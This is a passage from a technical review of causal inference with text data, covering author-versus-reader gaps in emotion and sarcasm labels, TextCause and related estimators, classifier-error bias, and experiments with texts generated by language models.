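Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a model on authors' labels for messages from Vent. It predicted readers' labels better than authors' labels, with an F1 of 0.47 against 0.40 for the nine categories. We would expect this if readers respond only to the words, while authors' labels also reflect things the words leave out. But counting the answers of all five readers probably inflated the score on readers' labels, because it gave the model more ways to be right.

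### Sarcasm

Sarcasm is a harder test of reading, since the words and the meaning point in different directions. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three sincere tweets they had posted in the past. Authors also had to explain why the first was sarcastic and rewrite it plainly, and a linguist discarded the tweets with unclear explanations. Three readers then judged each of 459 test tweets, and the majority decided:

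| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author meant none | 50 | 322 |

Readers and authors agreed on 83% of the tweets, but because most tweets were sincere, they would have agreed on 66% by chance (kappa = 0.51). The readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%), and 50 of the 111 tweets they read as sarcastic (45%) were sincere. Oprea and Magdy chose readers of the same gender and country to reduce cultural differences in what counts as sarcasm, so a more varied panel might have done worse.

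Readers also tended to misread the same tweets. If each reader had independently recognised 64% of the sarcastic tweets and wrongly suspected 23% of the sincere ones, majority votes would have produced the table above, but any two readers would have had a kappa of only about 0.12. The actual figures were between 0.36 and 0.39. One sarcastic tweet thanked a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing. Its author explained that the writer had berated them there in front of a large audience. Readers who hadn't attended could easily take the thanks at face value.

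The sarcasm detectors of the time did far worse than people. The best had an F1 of 0.36 on these tweets, against 0.62 for the readers, although it had reached 0.87 on an older dataset that relied on hashtags. Those scores are now out of date, and later researchers have collected more sarcasm from its authors. Labat and colleagues describe one such collection, in English and Arabic, for which the writers again supplied sincere versions. At least for emotion, models have since overtaken human readers, which shows that a text can contain more information than its readers pick up. The language models that Li and colleagues tested beat readers, as did a small model that Bagdon and colleagues trained on authors' labels. The small model had an F1 of 0.51, against 0.46 for individual readers, though its lead over their majority vote was within the range of chance.

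### Does it matter who is reading?

Li and colleagues tested this with three readers per post who resembled the author and three who didn't. Individual readers who resembled the author averaged an F1 of 0.30 and the others 0.28, a small difference but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.023). Most of it came from recall, at 39% against 35%. The gap was much larger in the headline comparison, which used each group's majority view of each post. There the median F1 was 0.29 for similar readers and zero for dissimilar ones. But a group also scores zero if no emotion gets a majority, which may happen when three people choose among 28 labels.

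A reader's nationality can matter too. Oprea and Magdy describe a 2016 experiment in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had judged for sarcasm. Indian and American annotators disagreed with each other more than annotators of the same nationality did.

However, a shared background doesn't guarantee a shared reading. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) includes a group of three annotators who were all women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and members of one research group, and two of them still differed substantially. Training may matter as well. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025) judged which Reddit comments attacked a person or group. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.36 for crowd workers.

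This disagreement leads to confounding only if whatever shapes the reading is also linked to the text. Random misreading mostly makes real differences look smaller. If authors in one group of posts are angry 30 percentage points more often than in another, and readers misjudge a random 20% of posts in each group, the gap in the readers' labels will be 18 points.

In a hypothetical forum, groups A and B have the same number of members and write the same number of posts. The word "mate" appears in 80% of A's posts and 20% of B's, but it doesn't affect how rude anyone finds a post. Readers from A call 10% of posts rude, whoever wrote them, while readers from B call 30% rude.

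| Who reads what | Posts with "mate" rated rude | Posts without it rated rude |
|---|---|---|
| Readers get posts at random | 20% | 20% |
| Readers see only their own group's posts | 14% | 26% |

The two groups disagree by the same amount in both rows. The word "mate" appears to make posts politer only in the second row, because group membership there affects both the wording of a post and who reads it. A model trained on the second row's ratings would learn to treat "mate" as a sign of politeness.

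Li and colleagues' study belongs in the first row. They gave every post three similar and three dissimilar readers, so reader background had no systematic link with the text. Their results show that background affects reading, which is one of the two arrows that confounding requires. The other arrow, between background and text, is plausible on social media, where people largely read others like themselves, but the study didn't measure it.

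### Evidence of a common cause

Two studies come closer, because they measured something outside the text that could influence both the text and its label. The first, *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019), tested whether a user's earlier tweets could predict sarcasm in a new one. Oprea and Magdy converted each user's history into a list of numbers in four ways, and trained classifiers on the history alone, the new tweet alone, and both.

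They did this with two datasets. In one, a tweet counted as sarcastic if its author had added a hashtag such as #sarcasm, which the researchers then removed. They treated this as a record of the author's intention. In the other, three readers had voted on each tweet. The figures are F1 scores, with the best of the four methods wherever history was involved:

| Classifier's input | Author's hashtag (27,177 tweets) | Readers' vote (701 tweets) |
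|---|---|---|
| New tweet only | 0.863 | 0.711 |
| History only | 0.922 | 0.546 |
| Both | 0.934 | 0.739 |

A classifier given only the author's history predicted the author's hashtag better than one given the tweet. History alone predicted readers' votes poorly. To check that the tweets themselves didn't cause this difference, Oprea and Magdy relabelled the reader-labelled dataset by hashtag, and the best score from history alone rose from about 0.55 to 0.83. Of the 407 tweets in that dataset with a sarcasm hashtag, readers had judged 217 sincere.

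The bottom row, which matters most for confounding, shows that adding the author's earlier tweets raised the score on the author's own labels from 0.863 to 0.934. Something about the author, which those tweets partly reveal, therefore influences the label without being fully expressed in the tweet being labeled. With readers' votes, the gain was small and may well be chance, since the test set had only 62 tweets. This fits the argument that an author's circumstances can affect a stranger's label only through the text.

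The hashtag is an imperfect record of intention, though. None of the sarcastic tweets that authors later supplied for *iSarcasm* had one. Researchers who build hashtag datasets also usually take their sincere examples from random posts without the tags, so a user's history may partly indicate whether they tend to tag sarcasm. This tendency would still be a hidden cause of the label, but the collection method would have introduced or enlarged its effect. The improvement from 0.863 to 0.934 may therefore overstate how much an author's disposition matters in ordinary tweets.

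In the second study, the possible common cause is the event behind a post. Bagdon and colleagues asked authors to describe what had happened and readers to describe what they thought had happened, then ranked the posts by how closely the two descriptions matched. Readers' F1 for the author's emotion was 0.34 in the quarter of posts with the poorest matches and 0.61 in the quarter with the best. Some posts may be clearer than others about everything, which would produce the same pattern even if the event played no special role.

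They then trained a classifier on the authors' descriptions of the events instead of the posts. Its F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.60, so the descriptions contained information about the author's emotion that the posts had left out. This is more direct evidence that an event can influence both what someone writes and how they label it, while the text records only part of the event. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had asked each author to recall an event that caused a particular emotion. They deleted the word for that emotion, but people may still have described the event in a way that explained the emotion.

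The readers in this study were strangers who knew about the event only from the post, so the results don't show how much the event would also have influenced how friends who were there read the post.

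## Can the effect of wording be estimated from observed texts?

The effect of wording can be estimated from observed texts only under strong assumptions. Researchers can estimate how readers respond to a tone they perceive if the text records everything else that influences both the perception and the response. To estimate the effect of an author's choice to use that tone, they must also assume that readers recognise it. Pryzant and colleagues proved results of both kinds and built an algorithm, TextCause, to apply them. Its estimates were close to the true effect in most of their simulations. On real complaints, the estimated benefit of politeness varies several-fold with the method, and the true benefit is unknown.

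### Two effects of politeness

The seven variables in Pryzant and colleagues' graph of the complaints are:

- T, whether the customer means to be polite
- Z, the other properties the customer conveys, knowingly or not, such as topic and sentiment
- W, the text
- T̃, whether the clerk reads the complaint as polite
- Z̃, everything else the clerk takes from it
- T̂, a classifier's guess at the politeness
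- Y, whether the reply comes quickly

As before, the customer's intentions affect the reply only through the text and the clerk's two readings of it. A two-headed arrow joins T and Z because they tend to be correlated. The classifier uses only the text.

Pryzant and colleagues define two effects on this graph:

Writer's effect = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

Reader's effect = E[Y | do(T̃ = 1)] − E[Y | do(T̃ = 0)]

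The writer's effect is the change in quick replies if someone told every customer to write politely rather than not. The reader's effect is the change if clerks perceived every complaint as polite rather than not, with their other impressions unchanged. A customer deciding how to write needs to know the writer's effect, while a company checking whether its clerks favour polite customers needs to know the reader's effect.

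Ordinary records aren't enough to determine the writer's effect. Even if customers ticked a box to state their intention, the back-door path T ↔ Z → W → Z̃ → Y would stay open because Z is unrecorded. Adjusting for Z̃ would block that path, but it might also remove part of the effect. If a customer softens a complaint and gets a slower reply because it sounds less urgent, that delay is part of the effect of choosing to be polite.

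### Theorem 1: working from the reader's side

The clerk knows the customer's intentions only through the text, and the analyst has the text too. Theorem 1 uses this. Suppose that some summary of the text, Z̃ = f(W), predicts the reply as well as the full text does once we know T̃, so that E[Y | W] = E[Y | T̃, Z̃]. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

- **No unobserved confounding:** the text blocks every back-door path between T̃ and Y.
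- **Agreement of intention and perception:** T = T̃.
- **Overlap:** for some ε above zero, ε < P(T̃ = 1 | Z̃) < 1 − ε.

Under these assumptions,

Reader's effect = E_W{ E[Y | T̃ = 1, Z̃] − E[Y | T̃ = 0, Z̃] }

and the writer's effect has the same value. E_W means the average over all texts, so this is the adjustment formula from the first example with Z̃ in place of the difficulty of the case. The proof takes three steps:

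E[Y | do(T̃ = t)] = E_W{ E[Y | W, do(T̃ = t)] }
= E_W{ E[Y | T̃, Z̃, do(T̃ = t)] }
= E_W{ E[Y | T̃ = t, Z̃] }

The first step averages over texts, and the second replaces each text with its summary. The third replaces the intervention with observed records. This step requires no hidden confounding, and it requires overlap, which means that both kinds of complaint exist at each value of Z̃. Subtracting the result for t = 0 from the result for t = 1 gives the formula.

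Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael note in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) that the first assumption is plausible for randomly assigned annotators, who supplied the labels in several standard datasets. The assumption is doubtful for clerks who can see the customer's account, because a history of disputes might lead a clerk both to read a neutral complaint as rude and to delay replying.

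Adjusting for the entire text would violate overlap, because complaints with identical text look equally polite, leaving no polite and impolite complaints to compare. The summary therefore has to keep everything else in the text that influences the clerk and leave out the words that reveal politeness.

The second assumption matters only for the claim about the writer, and the printed proof covers only the reader's effect. Even if readers always perceive the writer's intention correctly, the two effects can differ, because politeness can change the clerk's other impressions. Suppose clerks always recognise politeness, and it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a quick reply. Suppose also that polite complaints are 50 points more likely to seem non-urgent, and that seeming non-urgent lowers the chance of a quick reply by 4 points. The reader's effect is then 10 points, while the writer's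 is 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8. The two are equal only if the intention affects the reply through T̃ alone.

### What if readers miss the tone?

The studies of emotion and sarcasm found that readers often misjudge what authors meant. To see how this changes the estimate, suppose that an intention to be polite affects the reply only through whether the clerk reads the complaint as polite, and that this reading adds 10 points for every complaint. Suppose also that clerks read 80% of politely meant complaints as polite, and 30% of the others.

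If every customer meant to be polite, 80% of complaints would get the 10-point benefit, an average of 8 points. If none did, 30% would still get it, an average of 3. The writer's effect is therefore 5 points, half the reader's effect. In general, under these simplifying assumptions,

Writer's effect = reader's effect × [P(T̃ = 1 | do(T = 1)) − P(T̃ = 1 | do(T = 0))]

The bracket equals 1 only if readers never make a mistake. Readers in the *iSarcasm* test recognised 70% of the sarcastic tweets and saw sarcasm in 13% of the sincere ones. At those rates, meaning a tweet sarcastically would have 57% of the effect of being read as sarcastic.

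When politeness helps some complaints more than others, the answer also depends on which complaints clerks misread. A customer who is angry enough to be elaborately polite may seem sarcastic, and advice to be polite could then do harm. Complaints and reply times alone can't reveal this, since neither records what the customer meant.

### Theorem 2: a classifier's mistakes

Analysts seldom know what the clerk perceived either. They usually put a classifier's guess, T̂, in place of T̃ in the formula for the reader's effect. Theorem 2 gives the resulting error. Let ε₀ be the share of complaints labelled polite that the clerk would not read as polite, and ε₁ the share labelled not polite that the clerk would. Among complaints with the same Z̃, let E₁ be the chance of a quick reply if the clerk perceives politeness and E₀ the chance if not. Each labelled group is a mixture:

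Labelled polite: (1 − ε₀)E₁ + ε₀E₀

Labelled not polite: ε₁E₁ + (1 − ε₁)E₀

Difference: (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)(E₁ − E₀)

Averaging the difference over texts gives the theorem:

Estimated effect = reader's effect − E_W[(E₁ − E₀)(ε₀ + ε₁)]

With a constant effect of 10 points and classifier error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the estimate is 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7. This is below the reader's effect of 10 but above the writer's effect, which is 5 if clerks misread complaints at the rates given earlier. An analyst who knows that classifier errors shrink estimates might therefore mistake 7 for a cautious estimate of the writer's effect.

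The theorem's error rates are the shares of the classifier's answers that are wrong, and these can be much worse than its usual accuracy figures suggest. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) studied LinkedIn job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. In the group where remote work was rarest, the model wrongly flagged 10 of the 3,502 jobs that weren't remote, or 0.3%. But it flagged only 26 jobs in total, so those 10 mistakes made up 38% of its flags. A classifier that looks for a rare kind of politeness would have the same problem.

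Such shrinkage can be large. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) revisits a study of over half a million speeches in the German parliament. The original study found that speeches in language more typical of women drew fewer reactions. Correcting for errors in the language measure made most of the estimated effects 50–100% larger.

### When is the sign safe?

Pryzant and colleagues call this bias "benign" because it makes an effect look smaller without reversing it. This requires that the classifier beat chance, so that its error rates ε₀ and ε₁ sum to less than 1, and that politeness affect the outcome in the same direction in every case. Suppose politeness adds 10 points in simple cases and subtracts 6 in hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The true average effect is +2. If the two error rates sum to 0.6 in simple cases and 0.1 in hard ones, the estimate is 0.5 × 10 × 0.4 − 0.5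 × 6 × 0.9 = −0.7.

The analyst must also adjust for the right Z̃. If Z̃ and T̃ together contain everything in the text that affects the reply, the classifier's mistakes carry no further information about the outcome. If they leave something out, the mistakes may carry such information. Pryzant and colleagues prove in a third theorem that, without any adjustment for the text, even a highly accurate classifier can produce a badly misleading estimate.

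Farahat found a reversal of this kind in real data. In the group where remote work was most common, jobs employers marked as remote paid about 5% more than the others, but jobs the model labelled remote paid about 4% less. The shrinkage formula predicts a gap of +3%. The model tended to miss remote jobs when a long posting mentioned the arrangement only once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. Employers' markings also contained errors, so the 5% isn't exact.

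### Correcting the classifier's errors

An older approach is to try to correct for classification errors. In *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) considered texts that give evidence about a treatment, such as doctor's notes that reveal whether a patient smokes. They estimated a classifier's error rates from a small hand-labelled sample, separately for each combination of outcome and confounder, and used those rates to estimate the true counts.

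Suppose a classifier catches 80% of polite complaints and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If it flags 380 out of 1,000 complaints, the true number of polite complaints, n, satisfies 0.8n + 0.1(1,000 − n) = 380, so n = 400. Solving for n involves dividing by the difference between the two rates, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A weak classifier that catches 50% and wrongly flags 40% would flag 440, and dividing by 0.1 gives 400 again. But if we estimated the rate of wrong flags as 42% from the hand-labelled sample, the answer would fall to 250.

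Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested the correction on synthetic data and on Yelp reviews, where they estimated the effect of a positive rating on whether other users marked the review as useful. The corrected estimates were extremely unstable. On the synthetic data, using the classifier's labels uncorrected worked better, probably because the classifier was almost perfect there. They suggest using the method to put bounds on the effect instead.

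Newer corrections also need hand-labelled texts but avoid dividing by small numbers. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes design-based supervised learning, which uses a sample of human labels to correct the bias in an analysis of machine labels. Only replacing machine labels with the available human ones can leave a bias, because the remaining labels still contain errors. In Farahat's correction, readers check a sample of both flagged and unflagged postings without seeing the pay. The correction raised the estimated pay gap for remote jobs from about 9% to 15%.

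These methods move the estimate towards what it would have been if humans had labelled every text. For politeness, those labels record how polite the hired labellers judged each complaint to be. The clerk may have read the complaint differently, and the customer may have meant something different from either reading.

### TextCause and its tests

The first of TextCause's two stages improves the labels. A list of polite words rarely labels a rude text polite, but it misses politeness expressed in other ways, so the algorithm trains a simple classifier to predict the word list's labels from the text. It then changes a "not polite" label to "polite" if the classifier gives politeness a probability above 50%, and leaves the other labels unchanged. In one test, Pryzant and colleagues let the classifier overwrite both kinds of label, and the estimate dropped from 14.6 points to 10.0. The true effect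 was 15.5.

The second stage adjusts for the text. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, converts each text into a list of numbers, b(W). From these numbers and any recorded covariates C, such as the type of product, the model learns to predict the outcome with and without the property. The estimate is the average gap between its two predictions:

(1/n) Σᵢ [Q̂(1, b(Wᵢ), Cᵢ) − Q̂(0, b(Wᵢ), Cᵢ)]

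To test this, Pryzant and colleagues used 17,000 real Amazon music reviews and simulated whether each one led to a click. The treatment was a five-star rating rather than one or two stars. Clicks depended on the rating and on a confounder, whether the product was a CD. The researchers varied the noise, the size of the effect and the strength of the confounding across eight settings, with true effects between 8 and 19 points.

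| Estimator | Average distance from the true effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Correction with known error rates | 0.13 |
| TextCause (improved labels and text adjustment) | 0.37 |
| Labels with random errors, 93% accurate, adjusted for product type | 2.35 |
| Word list, text adjustment only | 2.39 |
| Improved labels, adjusted for product type | 2.51 |
| Word list, no adjustment | 3.58 |
| Word list, adjusted for product type | 4.43 |

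The last two rows look odd because adjusting for the true confounder made the estimate worse. Confounding tended to push the estimates up while labelling errors pushed them down, so the adjustment removed the upward bias that had been offsetting the labelling errors.

Some of TextCause's accuracy may come from the same cancellation. Pryzant and colleagues write that methods adjusting for the text always underestimated the effect, but TextCause slightly overestimated it in all four settings with strong confounding. When confounding went from weak to strong, the true effect changed by at most 0.3 points, while TextCause's estimates rose by 0.7 to 1.1 points, about as much as the unadjusted estimates. This suggests that adjusting for the text left much of the confounding in place.

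The method also needs accurate initial labels. When the labels were less than 90% accurate, estimators without text adjustment sometimes did better than TextCause, and below 80% every method estimated the effect poorly.

Another test made the confounding strong enough to reverse the sign of the estimate. The true effect of positive reviews on clicks was −15 points, but the word list gave +6.3 after adjusting for product type, and improving the labels only lowered this to +4.2. TextCause gave +0.5, with a standard error of 1.3. Pryzant and colleagues take this as support for Theorem 2, which implies an estimate between zero and the true effect. An estimate near zero is better than a clearly positive one, but it would still lead an analyst to conclude that positive reviews made no difference.

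None of these tests measures whether readers recognise what authors mean, because the star rating stands for both the author's meaning and the reader's reading, which makes T = T̃ by construction. Two methods could perform equally well here even if, on real complaints, one's estimate were much further from the writer's effect than the other's.

### Does adjusting for the text remove the confounding?

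Later work has concentrated on the second stage of TextCause. Neubrander and colleagues tested it on Amazon reviews of health and personal-care products, with simulated outcomes. When the outcome was yes or no, its average error was 15.3 points under weak confounding and 23.7 under strong, compared with 15.1 and 23.5 without adjustment. It removed some of the bias when the outcome was continuous. They explain that TextCause trains its representation to predict outcomes but not the treatment, so the representation can discard features of the text that confound the two.

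Training the representation to predict the treatment creates the opposite problem, because the representation will encode the words that define the treatment. Neubrander and colleagues prove that if a model can guess the treatment from the representation with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of texts can have a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9. For most texts, the data therefore contain hardly any comparable text with the other tone.

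Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, reduce each text to two predicted outcomes, one with the property and one without it. Two complaints with the same pair of predictions count as comparable, however different their wording. A second model estimates how likely a complaint with that pair is to be polite, and the final estimate combines the two models. The estimate's error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so neither model has to be very accurate. In simulations, the nominal 95% confidence intervals of an estimator adapted from Pryzant and colleagues contained the true effect at most 2% of the time. Gui and Veitch's intervals contained it 57–87% of the time, still below the intended 95%.

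In Neubrander and colleagues' tests, Gui and Veitch's method left only 2–6% of reviews with a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Neubrander and colleagues instead hide the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" and "hated", while training the model. This reduced the error for yes-or-no outcomes to 2.9 points under weak confounding and 10.0 under strong confounding. Hiding words works best for properties that a list of words can define. Politeness is harder to hide because it also depends on what a customer asks for and how directly.

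Zhou and He (2023), in *Causal Inference from Text*, object that methods like TextCause treat everything in the text as a confounder, even though some of the content may influence only the treatment or only the outcome. They train a model to separate these parts. It is hard to check how well any such model works on real data, because the true confounders are unknown.

An analyst can at least ask how much lost information would change the conclusion. Lin and colleagues bound the bias from content that a representation omits:

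|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ measures the error in predicting the outcome, and ν grows as overlap gets worse. The analyst chooses C_Y and C_D to express how much of the outcome and the treatment the omitted content could explain. If the estimate is 0.10 (10 points), σ = 0.4 and ν = 2.5, the omitted content can't reverse the estimate's sign as long as C_Y × C_D is below 0.10. A richer representation usually lowers σ but raises ν, so keeping more of the text doesn't always make the estimate more robust. The bound covers only information lost from the text, so confounders that the text never contained need other remedies.

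### Estimates from real complaints

For the complaints to financial companies, Pryzant and colleagues matched complaints that got quick replies with similar ones that got slow replies. They compared the quarter of complaints that a classifier scored as most polite with the quarter it scored as least polite. Gui and Veitch later followed the same procedure.

| Analysis | Estimated effect of politeness on quick replies (points) |
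|---|---|
| **Pryzant and colleagues** | |
| No adjustment | 3.0 |
| Adjusted for recorded covariates | 4.0 |
| Text adjustment, original labels | 6.3 |
| Improved labels, no text adjustment | 9.6 |
| TextCause | 10.3 |
| **Gui and Veitch** | |
| No adjustment | −3.8 |
| Estimator adapted from Pryzant and colleagues | 19.5 |
| Gui and Veitch's estimator | 20.0 |

Pryzant and colleagues infer that there is a lot of confounding in real studies because the estimate rises from 3.0 to 10.3. However, most of the rise comes from changing the labels, which alone takes the estimate from 4.0 to 9.6. Adding the text adjustment then raises it by only 0.7. The new labels could raise the estimate because they are more accurate, or because they pick out something other than politeness.

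The unadjusted rows are just as troubling because they have opposite signs, even though they only compare two averages and require no causal assumptions. The teams must have selected different complaints or scored them differently. Matching quick replies with slow ones also makes slow replies far more common in the sample than they may be in practice, so even a correct estimate of 10 points wouldn't apply directly to all complaints.

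Neubrander and colleagues used the same source to test whether hedging, rather than confident wording, affects whether a company replies on time. Without adjustment, hedging appeared to reduce timely replies by 3.3 points. With their masking method, the estimated effect was −0.6, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3. TextCause gave −2.2 and was the only method whose interval excluded zero. They suspect that TextCause adjusted too little, but they can't be sure because the true effect is unknown.

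Experiments can supply that missing check for smaller changes in wording. *When do Words Matter?* (Wang and Culotta, 2019) used existing texts to estimate how replacing one word in a sentence changes readers' impressions, for example whether "boutiques" makes a rental's neighbourhood sound more desirable than "shops". The researchers then showed people versions of the sentences that differed only in that word, and the two sets of results agreed well. This agreement is encouraging for estimating the reader's effect, at least when the change is a single word and the outcome is an impression. Because the researchers set the wording in the experiments, there were no authors' intentions for readers to misunderstand.

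## Do experiments, proxies or sensitivity analysis solve the problem?

Each remedy deals with part of the problem. Assigning texts to readers at random removes confounding by the readers' traits, but a text's properties still vary together. Two imperfect proxies can correct for an unrecorded confounder if they come from separate texts and meet conditions that the data can't confirm. Sensitivity analysis shows how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion, but it doesn't remove any bias.

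### Randomising whole texts

Suppose a company assigns complaints to clerks at random and hides the customers' accounts from them. The clerks' own traits then can't confound a comparison of reply times for polite and less polite complaints, just as with randomly assigned annotators. But if polite customers mostly have simple cases, their complaints will still get quicker replies because the cases are simple.

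Survey experiments have the same difficulty. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) discusses experiments in which people read a description of a political candidate. Researchers want the effect of one feature of the description, such as military service, but they can usually randomise only the whole description. Candidates who served may also differ in occupation or family life. One possible target is the effect of service averaged over the other features, which depends on how common those features are. If service adds 6 points of support for candidates who are teachers and 2 for those who own businesses, the average is 4 points when the two occupations are equally common and 2.8 when 80% of candidates own businesses.

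Researchers can break the link between features by building the descriptions from parts. Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which Fong and Grimmer use a program to generate texts from attributes chosen in advance. The program can decide at random whether each description mentions military service, regardless of the candidate's occupation. This method suits facts that fit in a sentence or two, but it is harder to use with politeness, which runs through a whole complaint and affects its length and firmness.

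Other researchers look for influential phrases in existing texts. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) does this with randomly assigned texts, but must also assume that any influential features the model misses are independent of those it captures. Suppose the model detects expressions of thanks but misses brevity, and messages that express thanks tend to be short. The estimated effect of thanks will then include part of the effect of brevity. Because this assumption is hard to check, the paper recommends using the method to suggest features for a controlled experiment.

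Experimenters can also randomise the writers, for example by tossing a coin to decide which customers are advised to write politely. The advice is then unrelated to how difficult their cases are or how angry they already were, so comparing the two groups gives the effect of the advice. This effect is closer to the writer's effect than to the reader's effect, because it includes any misreading by clerks.

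### Generating texts that differ in one property

Language models make it easy to produce two versions of the same text. To study how politeness in prompts affects language models, *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) used a model to rewrite each prompt in the opposite tone. It checked the rewrites with cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that represent two texts and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The result was 0.932. A high score suggests that the topic stayed the same but doesn't show what else changed. "Please refund the fee today" and "Please refund the fee when you can" would probably score high, though only the first is urgent.

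Even a faithful rewrite can violate the consistency assumption, because there are several ways to make a prompt politer, such as adding "please", turning a demand into a question, or apologising for the trouble. *Compared to What?* (2026) calls such an intervention ill-defined and proposes comparing its effect with that of harmless rewording. If making prompts politer changes a model's answer 12% of the time, and paraphrases that keep the tone change it 9% of the time, most of the apparent effect comes from the rewording itself.

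Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, change the text by intervening inside the model that writes it. As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts these into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Many entries, or features, then correspond to something a person can name, such as insults or Marxism. To strengthen a feature, the researchers push the activations in its direction:

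a′ = a + α × ‖a‖ × d

Here a is the list of activations, ‖a‖ is its overall size, d is the feature's direction, and α sets the strength of the push.

They had three models write replies to political advertisements, Reddit comments and public comments at Californian council meetings. One speaker wanted to ban leaf blowers. With no push towards insults, the model's reply strongly supported the ban. With a push of α = 0.2, the reply favoured balancing the environment with practical needs, and at α = 0.5 it mocked the speaker. The push changed the reply's position as well as its tone, so if readers rated the mocking reply as less persuasive, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

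Feldman and colleagues therefore adjusted for the rest of the text. They measured how strongly the feature appeared in each reply and compared the top fifth (T = 1) with the bottom fifth (T = 0). They adjusted using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a reply. But the embedding also contains the feature, so a classifier could predict T from it almost perfectly, and overlap fails.

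Their solution, residualization, subtracts from each number in the embedding, xⱼ, the value that T would predict:

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − E[xⱼ | T]

A simpler version deletes the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because that component held much of the information about T. The tests of both versions used more than 600,000 generated replies, with simulated outcomes and a true effect of 5. The table gives the average size of the error for features that responded reasonably well to steering.

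| Model that wrote the replies | Full embedding | Residualized | First component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Adjusting for the full embedding missed most of the effect. Residualizing the embeddings or deleting the first component removed most of that error, but both corrections were less reliable for features that responded poorly to steering. For those features in Qwen, the average error was 379 with residualized embeddings and 0.8 with the first component deleted.

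The correction can also remove information that the adjustment needs. Suppose politeness raises the chance of a quick reply by 5 percentage points and every extra 10 words lowers it by 2. Polite complaints average 120 words and rude ones 100, so the raw gap is only 1 point. Comparing complaints of equal length would recover the 5-point effect. But T has only two values, so subtracting the length it predicts means subtracting each group's average. A polite complaint of 120 words and a rude one of 100 then both have a corrected length of zero. The analysis treats them as equally long, and the estimate is 1 point again.

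Neubrander and colleagues make the same objection to erasing all information about the treatment. Confounders predict the treatment by definition, so erasing everything that predicts it also removes the confounders. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because Feldman and colleagues computed the outcomes from the corrected embeddings, so whatever the correction removed had no influence on the outcome. The simulations also involved no human readers.

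They do prove a limit on the error:

|bias| ≤ 2Lδ

L is the most that the outcome can change per unit of difference in the rest of the text. δ is the largest difference that remains between the groups after adjustment. In the example, L is 0.2 points per word and δ is 20 words, so the bias is at most 8 points. Their proof supports a tighter bound of Lδ, or 4 points, which equals the error above. In practice nobody can calculate δ, because it depends on properties that the analyst hasn't measured.

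According to Lin and colleagues, Imai and Nakamura also show people texts generated by a model, but take the representation directly from that model. Wibisono and Wang write that Imai and Nakamura's 2026 extension estimates the effects of sequences of features and of their positions in the text.

### When the text reveals the treatment

The same difficulty arises when the text is used only to supply confounders. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) defines treatment leakage as a text's dependence on the treatment even after accounting for the confounder. The workers' profiles discussed earlier might reveal the training as well as the confounder, ability, if they list a certificate from the course. One measure of leakage is the share of words that describe the treatment, so a profile with 30 of its 300 words about the course has 10% leakage. This measure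 treats all words as equally informative, though the single word "certified" could reveal the training. When the treatment affects the tone throughout, no one can separate the affected passages from the rest, and the paper suggests measuring how much the text reveals about the treatment beyond what the confounder does.

In a study of politeness, leakage is unavoidable because the text contains the treatment. Gui and Veitch argue that the resulting lack of overlap is only apparent. They divide a text into a part that depends only on politeness, a part that depends only on other properties, and a part that depends on both. A "please" that would fit any complaint belongs to the first part and isn't needed for adjustment. Without it, the remaining text no longer reveals politeness with certainty, so there can be overlap.

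They don't have to identify these parts, because the two predicted outcomes for each text are enough for the adjustment. A courteous letter about a fee and a rude one about a lost card are comparable if each has a predicted 90% chance of a quick reply when polite and 85% when not. Because each text has only two numbers, an analyst can also see where overlap fails.

Gui and Veitch's method estimates a narrower effect because it holds fixed the part of the text that politeness and the other properties shape together. If a polite customer explains the dispute more gently, and the gentler explanation makes the case seem less urgent, the estimate may leave out this part of politeness's effect. Their theorem also relies on Pryzant and colleagues' assumptions about recognised tone and hidden confounding, so the method repairs overlap only where nothing important is missing from the text.

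Neubrander and colleagues hide the polite words by replacing them with placeholders. But if every polite complaint contains one placeholder and no rude complaint does, the placeholders reveal the tone as clearly as the words did. To address this, they train the model on masked text and then apply it to the original text.

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* addresses overlap when the text supplies the confounders but doesn't contain the treatment. Irrelevant words can still make a model far too confident about who received the treatment, because some words in a long text will predict it by chance. The method learns a weight for each word, favours solutions that rely on few words, and penalises dependence between the errors in predicting the treatment and the errors in predicting the outcome. Under its assumptions, such dependence shows that the selected words are insufficient,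 but they may be insufficient even when none is found.

The paper tested this on real notes about intensive-care patients with sepsis, using infection-related keywords to simulate treatments and outcomes. An estimated probability of treatment is extreme here if it is below 3% or above 97%.

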